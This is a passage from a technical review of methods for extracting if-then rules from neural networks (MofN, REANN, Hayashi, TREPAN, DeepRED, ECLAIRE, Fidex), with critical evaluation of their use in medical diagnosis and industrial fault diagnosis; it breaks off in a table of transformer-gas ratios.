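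The single rule "at least 2 of a, b and c" is shorter and almost right. It fails only when b, c and d are yes and a is no, because the sum is then 6 and the unit does not fire. Its fidelity is 15 out of 16, or about 94%, if every pattern is counted equally. But if b, c and d were symptoms that usually occur together, many patients would show the pattern on which the rule fails, and its fidelity across all patients would be much lower.

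The hand calculation follows the subset algorithm, which tries single conditions, then pairs, then triples, and finally removes redundant rules. An input with a positive weight can support a rule's conclusion only when it is "yes", and one with a negative weight only when it is "no". Each input is therefore either in the rule or left out, so n inputs give 2ⁿ combinations. Four inputs give 16, the 13 features of the heart data would give 8,192, and 57 inputs would give about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

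Even a perfect search may return too many rules to read. If a unit has 20 inputs of equal weight and fires when at least 10 of them are "yes", an exact list needs one rule for every choice of 10 inputs, or 184,756 rules. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) notes that Golea proved that extracting rules from multilayer networks is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

The number of rules multiplies further when rules for single units are combined to describe a whole network. If the output unit fires when hidden units h1 and h2 both fire, and three rules describe each of them, substituting these rules into the output rule gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The procedure also treats each hidden unit as either on or off, although a sigmoid unit can output 0.6. El Mekkaoui and colleagues raise the more basic objection that networks tend to spread one concept over many hidden units and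 use each unit for many concepts, so a rule about a single unit may describe nothing that a doctor or engineer would recognise.

### M-of-N rules, pruning and discretising

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's MofN algorithm, published in 1993, shortens the search by treating connections with similar weights as one group. In the example, a, b and c form a group with an average weight of 4. Two "yes" answers in the group give a sum of 8, or 7 if d is also "yes", while one gives 4 or 3. Since d can no longer change the outcome, the algorithm drops it and leaves the rule "at least 2 of a, b and c". For the unit with 20 equal weights, a single rule replaces all 184,756.

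Such rules are compact but can be hard to understand because, as Duch and colleagues point out, the region in which an M-of-N rule holds can have a complex shape. The algorithm also assumes that units switch abruptly between off and on. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as decompositional, whereas Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, classify it as eclectic.

Another approach is to simplify the network before extracting rules from it. *An Algorithm to Extract Rules from Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Islam, 2010) describes one such procedure, REANN. It starts training with one hidden unit and adds more until the error is acceptable. It then removes connections whose weights are too small to matter, retrains the network, and repeats this until accuracy falls below a set level.

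The program next discretises the hidden units, replacing their continuous outputs with a few fixed values. It goes through the training cases one by one, adding each unit's output to an existing cluster if it is close enough and otherwise starting a new one. It then replaces every output in a cluster with the cluster's average. If these rounded values make the network too inaccurate, the program narrows the clusters and tries again. Finally, it finds rules that predict the class from the rounded values and rules that predict the rounded values from the features, and merges the two sets.

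On a standard set of 699 breast tumours with nine features, the smallest network kept one hidden unit, five connections and three features. The hidden unit needed only three values, 0.987, 0.004 and −0.986. From this network REANN extracted one rule, that a tumour is benign if its rescaled measurements are at most 0.6 for clump thickness, 0.5 for bare nuclei and 0.3 for mitosis, and malignant otherwise. The rule and the network each classified 96.3% of the test cases correctly.

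The result on diabetes is less clear. The rule uses only glucose and age, although pruning had left all eight features in the network. The rule and the network each classified 294 of 384 patients correctly (76.56%), but Kamruzzaman and Islam do not report fidelity, so the rule and the network may still disagree on some patients.

Pruning also changes what the rules explain, because they describe the simplified network. A hospital that already uses a network would have to replace it with the pruned one before the rules applied. It would also have to replace its network if the rules came from one trained with a penalty on complexity, or from one retrained to make its rules easier to extract, as in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* by González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz.

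### Hayashi's algorithm: leaving inputs unknown

*A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules* (Hayashi, 1990) presents a method that extracts rules without pruning or an exhaustive search. Hayashi developed it for a network that diagnoses liver and bile disorders from blood tests. Each unit in the network, which he calls a cell, has a value of +1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for unknown.

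To find a rule, the program sets a few inputs and leaves the rest unknown. For each cell, it computes the weighted sum of the known inputs, including the bias. It then adds up the absolute values of the unknown inputs' weights, which gives the most those inputs could add or subtract. If the absolute value of the weighted sum is larger than this total, the unknown inputs cannot reverse the result, and the cell becomes true or false. Otherwise it stays unknown.

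The unit from the worked example has the same weights in this coding and a bias of −2. If a and b are true, the known evidence is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. The unknown c and d can lower this by at most 3 + 1 = 4, so the program accepts "a and b". If b and c are true, the evidence is 5, but a and d could lower it by 6, so the output is undecided. Adding "not d" raises the evidence to 6, and a could lower it by only 5, so the program accepts "b and c and not d". The test confirms the three exact rules.

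Hayashi's program avoids testing every combination by setting one input at a time. After each one, it computes the network's output and, if the output is still unknown, works backwards from it to choose the next input. It picks the unknown connection with the largest weight. If that connection comes from a hidden cell, the program moves to that cell and picks its unknown input with the largest weight. It then sets the chosen input to whichever value pushes the sum further in its present direction, and repeats this until the output is decided.

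In the example unit, input a has the largest weight, so a search that starts from b or c always tries a next. It finds "a and b" and "a and c" but never "b and c and not d". It also finds rules for the opposite conclusion, such as "if d and not a, the unit does not fire", which in diagnosis would exclude a disease. Every rule the program accepts holds for the network without exception, but the list may be incomplete.

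In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun later developed validity interval analysis, which provides guarantees for ranges of measurements. The method takes an interval for each input and uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to work out which outputs are consistent with those intervals. If a rule's conditions exclude every output except the one it predicts, the rule is correct for the network.

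Hayashi's program extracts rules written in words. Three input cells represent each blood test, and the number of true cells rises from one to three as the result becomes more abnormal. After finding a rule's conditions, the program adds a phrase such as "very important" or "moderately important" to each one. It also adds a phrase such as "very true" or "possibly true" to the whole rule, depending on the relative size of the output cell's weighted sum.

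### TREPAN: learning from the network's answers

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-building program whose results on heart disease and promoters appear in the first section, is a pedagogical method. Ordinary decision-tree learners have less data for each new question as the tree grows. If 300 patients enter at the top, perhaps ten reach a question near the bottom, too few to choose the next question reliably. TREPAN avoids this by generating as many new cases as it needs and using the network to classify them.

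The new cases must meet the conditions of their branch in the tree. For a branch that contains only patients over 60 with high cholesterol, the program draws random values for every feature within these two constraints. It considers at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, before it chooses a question.

One weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. Because real features are related, some generated patients will have combinations of values that no real patient has. The tree may then use some of its questions to reproduce the network's behaviour on these unrealistic cases.

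TREPAN extends the tree at the branch where it can gain the most fidelity to the network. For each open branch, it multiplies the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40% of cases reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A branch that 10% of cases reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

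Questions can take the M-of-N form. The program starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, each time either keeping the number that must hold or raising it by one. From "a" it can reach "2 of a and b" and then "2 of a, b and c", the short rule of the worked example. A branch ends when a statistical test indicates that the network gives at least 95% of the cases there the same class. Craven and Shavlik also capped the tree at 15 questions, and on the heart data the trees averaged about 12.

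Because TREPAN needs only the network's answers, it works with any network, and equally with classifiers that are not networks.

### Deep networks, layer by layer

Most older decompositional methods handle a single hidden layer. DeepRED, which Zilke and colleagues published in 2016, extends one of them to deep networks by working backwards from the output. It first fits a decision tree that predicts the class from the outputs of the last hidden layer. This might give the rule "if h2 is above 0.5 and h1 is at most 0.6, then class 1". It then fits a new tree for each of the two conditions, using the outputs of the layer before, and repeats this until the conditions refer to input features. Finally, it substitutes the intermediate rules into each other to get rules that predict the class from the input features.

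The substitution takes a lot of time and memory because the combinations multiply. If a rule has five conditions and three rules describe each condition, substitution produces 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the multiplication repeats at every layer. DeepRED deletes contradictory combinations as it goes, but about 46% of the test runs still exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours.

DeepRED can find patterns that a tree fitted to the network's answers misses. Zilke and colleagues tested it on a network with eight yes/no inputs that outputs "yes" when an odd number of inputs are "yes". No single input helps predict the answer, so a tree program has no good first question, and the tree fitted to the network's answers did no better than guessing. DeepRED reproduced the network perfectly from 150 of the 256 possible input combinations. However, the researchers had built the network by hand, and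 its layers divide the problem into easy steps, which favours DeepRED. The extracted rules were also hardly an explanation, since there were 128 of them with eight conditions each.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, a program that avoids DeepRED's multiplication of rules. For each hidden layer separately, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's class from that layer's outputs. It then treats the whole condition part of each rule, such as "h2 above 0.5 and h1 at most 0.6", as a single yes/no question, records the answer for every training case, and learns rules that predict a "yes" from the features. If it finds four such rules, they replace the original rule. DeepRED describes the two conditions separately and then combines the descriptions. ECLAIRE's running time therefore grows polynomially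 with the number of cases, at worst with its cube, instead of exponentially.

The two programs and REM-D, an improved version of DeepRED, extracted rules from a network with two hidden layers that predicts a subtype of breast tumour from gene activity. For comparison, the team fitted a tree to the network's answers without looking inside it.

| Method | Uses the hidden layers | Fidelity | Rules | Time |
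|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree fitted to the network's answers | No | 93.0% | 22 | 21 s |
| DeepRED (updated) | Yes | 92.3% | 4,141 | 329 s |
| REM-D | Yes | 92.3% | 1,573 | 155 s |
| ECLAIRE | Yes | 94.7% | 48 | 61 s |

ECLAIRE is clearly the best of the three layered methods, but its fidelity is only 1.7 points higher than the simple tree's, and it uses more than twice as many rules. On an artificial task in which only the combination of two features determines the class, ECLAIRE reached 91.4% and the tree 53%. In recognising 26 letters, ECLAIRE did worse than the tree (55.7% against 60.3%), and neither came close to describing the network. Reading the hidden layers seems to help mainly when features matter in combination and are uninformative on their own.

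Several of ECLAIRE's rules can apply to one patient, and the class with the most votes from those rules becomes the prediction. The full explanation of a prediction therefore includes every rule that applied and the class it voted for.

### DIMLP and Fidex: a network with known boundaries

Guido Bologna and Christian Pellegrini changed the network instead of the extraction method. An ordinary network can separate two classes with a curved surface, which rules with thresholds can only approximate. In their discretized interpretable multilayer perceptron (DIMLP), the borders between classes run only along known values of single features.

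The first hidden layer is modified so that each unit receives only one feature and has a staircase activation function, which approximates the sigmoid in, for example, 50 steps. A unit's output therefore changes only when its feature crosses the edge of a step. The layers above can be of any kind, because they receive only these stepped values.

The edges follow from the weight w and bias b of the unit. With 50 steps between −5 and 5, each step is 0.2 wide, and edge number k lies at

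x = (−5 − b + 0.2k) / w.

For w = 2 and b = −1, the edges lie at −1.9, −1.8 and so on up to 3.0. If the other features stay the same, measurements of 0.42 and 0.48 give the same output, but the output may change between 0.48 and 0.52. All cases that fall between the same edges on every feature get the same class, so a rule whose thresholds lie on these edges can match the network's class boundaries exactly.

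An ensemble of 25 such networks with 100 features and 100 steps has 250,000 edges. The original extraction algorithm became impractical at such sizes because its running time grew with the fourth power of both the number of features and the number of steps. *Fidex and FidexGlo* describes Fidex, a much faster algorithm that explains one case at a time. Its running time grows only in proportion to each of these numbers.

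Fidex begins with an empty rule, which covers every training case. At each step it tries all the edges as conditions and adds the one that raises fidelity most. Fidelity is the share of cases covered by the rule that the network puts in the same class as the case being explained. Suppose the network classifies 20 of 100 compressors as degraded, and an engineer wants to know why compressor 7 is among them. The empty rule has a fidelity of 20%. Adding "outlet temperature above 580" leaves 24 compressors, 18 of which the network classifies as degraded, so fidelity rises to 75%. Adding "pressure at most 30" leaves 15, all classified as degraded, so fidelity reaches 100% and the search stops.

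This greedy search is fast but may miss a shorter rule because it never reconsiders a condition. A fidelity of 100% also applies only to the training cases, and by default a rule may cover as few as two of them.

FidexGlo turns these local rules into a global explanation. It runs Fidex on every training case, sorts the resulting rules by how many cases they cover, and keeps them in that order until they cover every training case. For a new case, the program first looks for a matching rule in this set and runs Fidex again if there is none, according to the software documentation, HES-XPLAIN's *FidexGlo*.

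When a case satisfies rules for different classes, FidexGlo keeps only the rules that agree with the network's prediction. Without the network, the rules would leave such cases undecided. This approach makes sense when the aim is to explain a prediction the network has already made. However, with two classes, conflicting rules can never count as a disagreement with the network, which probably contributes to the fidelity of over 99% that *Fidex and FidexGlo* reports on several small data sets.

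The method requires a network with a staircase layer, so it cannot explain every network already in use. It also covers random forests and gradient-boosted trees, two popular ways of combining many decision trees, which are special cases of DIMLP ensembles because their borders already consist of thresholds. *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks* (Bologna and Hayashi, 2017) studied versions with more layers. The 2025 work added convolutional networks, which classify images, by placing a fixed staircase layer directly after the input. On handwritten digits, the rules agreed with these networks on more than 96% of test images. The rules' conditions concern the brightness of single pixels, so a reader has to see them drawn on the image to understand them.

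### Which methods produce words

Among the methods described here, only Hayashi's produces rules in words. The others give numeric thresholds or yes/no conditions.

| Method | What it uses of the network | Form of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| MofN | Groups of similar weights | "At least M of these N" yes/no conditions |
| Hayashi's algorithm | Individual weights | Degrees of abnormality, with words for importance and truth |
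| TREPAN | Only its answers | Tree of numeric thresholds and M-of-N questions |
| REANN | Hidden outputs, after pruning | Numeric thresholds |
| DeepRED and ECLAIRE | Outputs of every hidden layer | Numeric thresholds |
| Fidex and FidexGlo | Edges of the first layer, and its answers | Numeric thresholds |

Hayashi's rules are in words because he expressed the inputs in words before training. His network receives only the degree of abnormality of a blood test, not its exact result, so neither the network nor the rules can distinguish between values within the same degree. If the rules use thresholds instead, the network can use the finer measurement, but the doctor or engineer has to judge whether a value such as 580 is high.

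Recent work adds clinical terms to rules after they are extracted. Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, used FidexGlo on an ensemble of 30 DIMLP networks that estimates the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The program extracted 207 rules with an average of 3.5 numeric conditions each. Several rules can apply to one patient and repeat the same feature, which makes it hard to see what matters most.

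The team therefore scores each feature by its occurrence in the rules that apply to the patient, using TF-IDF, a formula from search engines that favours words frequent in one document but rare in others. They then group the features into clinical factors and show the patient or doctor the weight of each factor. In their tests, a plain count of how often a feature occurs in the applicable rules reflected the classifier's behaviour better than TF-IDF. The grouping hides the thresholds, so a doctor who sees only the factors cannot check the rules' conditions against the patient's measurements.

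## What have such rules shown in medical diagnosis and prognosis?

Readable rules help a doctor only if they classify patients correctly. Hayashi ran an early test on the liver diagnosis system for which he developed his extraction method. He used the records of 536 patients from a Japanese university hospital, whom physicians had already diagnosed with one of four disorders: alcoholic liver damage, cancer that started in the liver, cirrhosis or gallstones. The records gave each patient's sex and the results of nine blood tests. Hayashi randomly assigned 373 patients to a training group and kept the other 163 for testing.

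He trained the network on 345 of the 373, apparently after removing cases that contradicted one another. It diagnosed all of these correctly but only 123 of the 163 test patients (75.5%), so it had partly memorised its training data. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that separates classes with weighted sums of the measurements, correctly diagnosed 106 test patients (65.0%), 17 fewer than the network.

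### A score higher than the network's own

Hayashi's program extracted 48 rules from this network, 12 that confirm a disorder and 36 that exclude one. He tested four confirming and eight excluding rules together and reported a total accuracy of 87.7%, 12 points higher than the network's. Rules that reproduce a network closely should be about as accurate as the network, so the difference needs an explanation.

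Hayashi did not state which patients he tested the rules on or how he chose the 12 rules. The percentage could equally be 143 of the 163 test patients, 327 of the 373 training patients, or 470 of all 536. If he tested them on the training patients, the rules did worse than the network, which made no errors on those patients.

He may also have scored the rules more generously. *Combining neural network predictions for medical diagnosis* (Hayashi and Setiono, 2002) describes two criteria from earlier studies of these patients. The strict criterion requires the network's highest output to belong to the true disorder. The looser one also accepts the second-highest output, because a patient can have more than one of the disorders. Hayashi and Setiono trained 30 ordinary networks, which were right on 72% of the test patients under the strict criterion and 90% under the looser one.

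Rules that exclude a diagnosis could also raise the score, if Hayashi counted each of them separately. In the test group that Hayashi and Setiono describe, 35 of the 163 patients had cirrhosis, so the statement "this patient does not have cirrhosis" is true of 79% of them without any blood test results.

Even the 75.5% is somewhat uncertain. Hayashi (1992), in *Fuzzy Neural Network and Its Application to Medical Diagnosis*, reported 77.3% on 163 test patients for a later version of the network. Hayashi and Setiono give 77.3% as the looser score of an early fuzzy network, whose strict score was 56.4%. It is unclear whether these are the same result. If they are, Hayashi's earlier figures may also be looser scores, and the comparison with discriminant analysis is fair only if he scored both methods the same way. He also published none of the 48 rules, so doctors cannot judge them by their content.

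Later work on the same disorders shows that greater readability can reduce accuracy. Hayashi, Setiono and Yoshida (1999) applied newer extraction algorithms in *Diagnosis of hepatobiliary disorders using rules extracted from artificial neural networks*. For a further comparison of two such algorithms, they pruned their networks to a few hidden units and connections. According to Hayashi and Setiono, the pruned networks averaged 54% under the strict criterion, 18 percentage points lower than the unpruned ones.

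The most accurate system, by Hayashi and Setiono, was also the hardest to read. It fed the outputs of four groups of networks, each biased towards one disorder, into a further network. The best version correctly classified 83.5% of the 163 test patients, but this figure is probably optimistic because they chose that version from nine settings compared on the same patients. They extracted no rules from this system.

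### Short rules for an easy benchmark

Simple rules do much better on the 699 breast tumours that Kamruzzaman and Islam used to test REANN, of which 458 were benign and 241 malignant. A physician at the University of Wisconsin examined cells from each tumour and graded nine of their properties from 1 to 10. Duch and colleagues present several rule sets for these data. The simplest classifies a tumour as benign if its grade for uniformity of cell size is 1 or 2, and as malignant otherwise.

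| Rule set | Cancers missed (of 241) | Benign tumours classed as malignant (of 458) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell size only | 12 | 41 | 92.4% |
| Cell size and texture of the cell nucleus | 26 | 10 | 94.9% |
| Four rules with more features | 5 | 11 | 97.7% |

The second rule set is more accurate than the first because it raises far fewer false alarms, but it misses more than twice as many cancers. A doctor who considers a missed cancer much worse than a needless biopsy would prefer the first set, which has a single condition.

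Duch and colleagues also tried a fuzzy version of the four rules, with gradual thresholds. For the 16 remaining errors, it gave the wrong class almost 100% confidence, which suggests that these tumours were not borderline cases.

These results are weak evidence of how a rule would perform in a clinic, partly because the task is easy. One feature gives 92.4% accuracy, so a sophisticated method can gain only about seven points, and each point is seven tumours. REANN's three-condition rule, which came from a trained network, was 96.3% accurate on its test cases. The gap between that and 97.7% is ten tumours in the whole set, and the choice of test cases could easily produce that difference.

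The second reason is that the physician did much of the work by grading the cells before any program processed the data. Grading how uniform the cells look takes training and judgement, and another physician might grade the same cells differently. The rules classify the grades, so their accuracy elsewhere depends on whether doctors there grade cells in the same way.

The third reason is that more than a third of the patients in the benchmark had cancer. The one-condition rule classifies 270 of the benchmark's tumours as malignant, and 229 of those (85%) were malignant. If a clinic examined 1,000 lumps, of which 50 were malignant, and the rule made errors at the same rates, it would detect about 48 of the cancers but also raise about 85 false alarms. Only 36% of its alarms would then be correct.

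### When the data hold little information

Duch and colleagues got very different results on a prognosis task. Doctors at the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana had recorded nine features of 286 breast cancer patients, including age, tumour size, the number of affected lymph nodes and the degree of malignancy. The cancer returned in 85 of them. A program that predicts "no recurrence" for everyone would therefore be 70.3% accurate.

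A decision tree and a neural network that builds rules as it trains both usually arrived at the same single rule: if more than two lymph nodes are affected and the tumour has the highest degree of malignancy, the cancer will return. This rule is 76.2% accurate. It applies to 37 patients and is right about 27 of them, but it misses the other 58 patients whose cancer returned, so its sensitivity is 32%. Duch and colleagues call this knowledge trivial for a doctor.

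Adding more rules did not improve accuracy, since rules cannot supply information that the measurements lack. A set of three rules was 77.6% accurate on the patients from whose data it was extracted. To estimate accuracy on new patients, Duch and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the patients into ten groups and tests on each group after training on the other nine. The three rules then averaged only 73.5%, less than the single rule. A neuro-fuzzy system with 20 rules did only slightly better than predicting "no recurrence" for everyone, and another program that produced almost 100 definite rules did worse.

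### Do longer rule sets diagnose better?

Czmil (2023), in *Comparative Study of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers for Medical Applications*, compared 16 rule-learning programs on 12 medical data sets of 80 to 830 patients each. Ten were public benchmarks, including the Wisconsin and Ljubljana data. The other two came from earlier research projects, one on complications after cervical cancer surgery and one on type 1 diabetes in children. Czmil groups all 16 programs as fuzzy, but several produce rules with crisp thresholds, and none extracts its rules from a neural network.

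One of her measures was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the predictions are no better than random guessing. It is high only if the program does well on both ill and healthy patients. The table gives averages for six of the programs over all data sets, under tenfold cross-validation.

| Program | How it builds rules | Number of rules | Length in characters | MCC |
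|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R | Divides the single best feature into ranges | 3.3 | 107 | 0.228 |
| GPR | Evolves fuzzy rules with only "low" and "high" | 4.0 | 156 | 0.459 |
| C4.5Rules | Converts a decision tree into rules | 8.4 | 392 | 0.446 |
| Ripper | Grows rules, then prunes them | 16.2 | 981 | 0.452 |
| OIGA | Evolves ranges, adding one feature at a time | 30.0 | 20,958 | 0.457 |
| DT Oblique | Builds a tree that asks about weighted sums of features | 61.2 | 32,457 | 0.402 |

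Czmil's figures hardly support her conclusion that programs with good results tend to produce long and complex rules. Across all 16 programs, the rank correlation between rule length and MCC is only about −0.06. GPR has the highest MCC with four rules, while DT Oblique produces the longest rules and ranks twelfth. Very simple rules do perform poorly, though. 1R and EACH, which stores boxes around past cases, have the fewest rules and the two lowest scores.

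The top programs scored almost the same. The MCC of GPR did not differ significantly from that of nine other programs, and scores varied much more between data sets and test groups (standard deviation about 0.34) than between first and tenth place (a gap of 0.02). A hospital would therefore learn more from testing a few programs on its own patients than from the average ranking. Czmil ran the programs with their default settings and wrote the GPR implementation herself, so other programs might have done better with more tuning.

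Her results do not show how many ill patients each program missed. She averages sensitivity over both classes, and the specificity column repeats the same numbers for every program.

For the diabetes data, GPR produced two rules: "if the step count is high, then class 1" and "if vigorous activity is high and sedentary time is high, then class 1". All other children go to class 0. The 1R rules use only the step count. They put children in class 0 up to 55,333 steps, in class 1 up to 58,288, in class 0 again up to 60,294, and in class 1 above that. These rules are easy to read, but it is hard to think of a medical reason for the narrow bands in the middle.

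OIGA had the highest average accuracy in the comparison, at 86%. Its first rule for the diabetes data begins by requiring the feature "sex" to be greater than 1.67 and less than 1.20, which no number satisfies. The program may use such an impossible range to mark a feature it ignores, but a doctor could not tell this from the rule.

All 230 children in the diabetes task were patients at a diabetes clinic, and doctors often advise children with diabetes to exercise. The step count may therefore reflect how a child lives after the diagnosis. If so, the rule would not help a doctor recognise the disease in a child who has just fallen ill.

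### Predicting a rare complication

PRE-ACT, a European research project, built the DIMLP ensemble that estimates the risk of arm swelling after breast radiotherapy. An arm can swell when surgery or radiation damages the lymph vessels. The project pooled data from three earlier studies, as Umbrico and colleagues describe. Of the 4,177 women who met the selection criteria, 259 (6.2%) developed the condition. The team counted an arm as swollen if its circumference had grown by at least 5%, allowing for any change in the other arm.

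The team compared this ensemble of networks with a random forest, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Such classifiers give each patient a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but also increases the share of healthy patients who get a false alarm. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against that share for every possible threshold.

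The AUC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two affected patients have scores of 0.7 and 0.4 and three unaffected ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each affected patient with each unaffected one gives six pairs, and only the pair 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every affected patient above every unaffected one has an AUC of 1.

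In ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, the networks had an average AUC of 0.832 and the random forest 0.824. The AUC varied by about 0.003 between repetitions, so the networks' advantage is consistent but very small. Their risk estimates also matched the observed frequencies slightly better. All the patients came from the same three studies, so the small variation between repetitions does not measure how much the AUC would change at a new hospital.

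The 0.832 is also the networks' result. FidexGlo produced the 207 rules from all the patients, so none were left for an independent test. To study the explanations, Umbrico and colleagues built a predictor from the rules alone, which takes a vote weighted by each rule's confidence. They ran it on 3,670 of the women and left out 507 who lacked a usable explanation.

The rule predictor predicted that 1,044 of these women, or 28.4%, would develop swelling. Only 259 women in the whole data set did, so at least 785 of the warnings, or about three in four, were false. That rate may be acceptable if the response is a compression sleeve, but less so if doctors change the radiotherapy. The predictor's scores also lay close to 0 or 1, so a patient could not treat them as her probability of swelling.

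The rules agree with medical knowledge. Body mass index has the greatest influence in the rule set as a whole, and the number of affected lymph nodes and the radiotherapy technique also have above-average influence. Clinical studies had already linked all three to arm swelling. This agreement makes it less likely that the networks learned something absurd, but it gives doctors no new risk factor.

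The team applied LIME, a feature-attribution tool that fits a simple model around each patient, to the rule predictor. For more than 99% of the women, the five features LIME ranked as most influential included two that only record that information is missing, one about the radiotherapy technique and one about diabetes. This may be an error of the tool, since LIME reproduced the predictor only partly. But if the predictor does rely on missing entries, its predictions may reflect which of the three studies a woman came from, and that would not carry over to a new hospital.

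### How much testing there has been on new patients

Researchers can put a model through increasingly difficult tests. The easiest uses patients held out from the same data. An external test uses patients from another hospital or a later period, and a prospective test uses patients who join after the model is fixed. A randomised trial can also show whether patients do better when doctors use the model.

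Hayashi's test patients came from the same hospital as his training patients. Czmil cross-validated within each data set, and Umbrico and colleagues did so within their pooled data. None of these studies tested its rules at a hospital outside its training data. The PRE-ACT team could have trained the networks on two of its studies and tested them on the third, but Umbrico and colleagues report only the pooled result and acknowledge that the model still needs independent data.

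A randomised trial called PRE-ACT-01 is prospectively testing the PRE-ACT model. In March 2024 the University of Leicester, which leads development of the tool, expected the trial to start towards the end of that year. The first patient joined on 7 October 2025, according to the trial's abstract in the congress book of ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society. The investigators aim to recruit 724 women at 35 centres in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom within 14 months.

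The trial had six active centres at the end of September 2025, according to *PRE-ACT*, the European Commission's CORDIS page on the project. By May 2026 the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), listed 27 recruiting centres, 26 in France and one in the Netherlands. The investigators will follow each woman for two years and expect to finish in January 2029, so the trial has no results yet. The tool lacks the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union.

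Half of the women, chosen at random, and their physicians see the predicted risk in a web application, along with the factors behind it and advice on prevention. For the other half, the program calculates the risk but nobody sees it. The main question is whether swelling is no more common in the informed group, with a tolerance of up to 6%. If this means percentage points and the usual rate is 6.2%, as in the training data, the tool could count as no worse than standard care even if swelling were nearly twice as common. A positive result on this question would therefore be weak evidence of a benefit.

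The trial will also measure how well the model predicts swelling. The uninformed group gives the cleaner test because nobody in it acts on the prediction. In the informed group, a woman with a high predicted risk may wear a sleeve and avoid the swelling, and a correct warning would be counted as a false alarm. But the uninformed group will have only about 362 women, and at a rate of 6.2% about 22 of them would develop swelling. With so few cases, an AUC of 0.83 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.1.

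Whether the explanations help will still be unknown after 2029, because the informed women in the trial receive the risk and its explanation together and no group receives the risk alone.

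## What have such rules shown in industrial fault diagnosis?

The PRE-ACT networks learned from 259 women whose arms had swollen, but an engineer training a program to recognise a failing machine may have plenty of data and records of only two failures. Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025), in *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, studied the compressed-air unit of trains on the Metro do Porto in Portugal, where 16 sensors each take a reading every second. Over three months, each sensor records nearly eight million readings, almost all of them from a healthy machine.

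Engineers can also check many rules against physics. A worn compressor wastes more work as heat, so the rule "if the outlet temperature is high, then the compressor is degraded" makes sense even without the data. But they may have little time to do so. The air unit in Porto opens the train's doors and has no backup, so a train whose unit fails cannot continue. Staff need about two hours' warning to take the train out of service safely.

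### Blocked tubes in a power station

In a steam power station, a condenser turns used steam back into water by running cold water through tubes. The pumps, pipes and tubes that carry the cold water form the circulating-water system, which uses seawater at the Malaysian station that Chee Peng Lim and colleagues studied. The group treated clogged tubes and poor heat transfer through the tubes as two separate classification tasks. *A Modified Fuzzy Min-Max Neural Network and Its Application to Fault Classification*, by Quteishat and Lim, describes the data as 2,439 samples with 12 features, mainly temperatures and pressures at the condenser's inlets and outlets.

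Tan (2001), in *Classification and Rule Extraction Using Artificial Neural Networks*, trained Fuzzy ARTMAP on the station's data and extracted rules from it. Tan found several limitations in these rules and therefore built a hybrid of Fuzzy ARTMAP and a second type of network that also works with boxes. Tan and Lim (2004), in *Application of an adaptive neural network with symbolic rule extraction*, still presented rules extracted from Fuzzy ARTMAP as a way to justify its predictions. Tan, Lim and Rao (2007), in *A hybrid neural network model for rule generation*, compared the rules of a hybrid network with those of Fuzzy ARTMAP. The hybrid's rules were less redundant, easier to interpret and consistent with the opinions of experts in maintaining the system.

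An invented rule illustrates such agreement: "if the pressure drop across the condenser is high and the water warms up a lot, then the tubes are blocked". Blocked tubes leave less room for the water, so the pressure drop rises. The smaller flow must carry away the same heat, so each litre warms up more. If the rule had "warms up little" instead, an engineer would suspect the network or the sensors.

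The engineers' agreement with the network's rules is useful but modest evidence. People easily recognise what they already know in a finished list of rules, and their approval does not measure how many blocked tubes the rules would detect. Asking the engineers to write their own rules before seeing the network's would have been a stricter test.

The rules of a fuzzy min-max network restate its boxes, so they are close to the computation itself. Quteishat and Lim (2008), in *A modified fuzzy min-max neural network with rule extraction*, added rule extraction to a modified network whose rules are less close to the computation. If the boxes are large, several of them can give a case nearly the same membership, so the modified network takes the boxes with the highest membership and chooses the one whose average training case lies nearest. If a classifier uses those averages, an engineer who has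 only the boxes, written as rules, cannot always tell which box decided the verdict.

On two benchmarks, the change did not improve the best result. On the diabetes data, the original network reached 76.56% at its best box size, and the version with both measures reached 72.4%. On the data for three species of iris, the figures were 94.0% and 93.3%. Any benefit must therefore come with large boxes, which also give short rule sets.

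### Gases in transformer oil

Engineers who diagnose power transformers already have published rules, with which a network's rules can be compared. Overheating and electrical discharges break down the oil that insulates and cools a transformer. The resulting gases dissolve in the oil, and a laboratory can measure them in a sample. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60599 uses three ratios between five gases. *Extração de Conhecimento em Forma de Regras Difusas* (Silva, 2013), a Brazilian doctoral thesis, gives the standard's table as follows.

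| Fault | Acetylene / ethylene | Methane / hydrogen | Ethylene / ethane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial discharge | Any | Below 0.1 | Below 0.2 |
| Low-energy discharge | Above 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Above 1 |
| High-energy discharge | 0.6 to 2.5 | 0.1 to 1 | Above 2 |
| Overheating below 300 °C | Any | Above 1, but not decisive | Below 1 |
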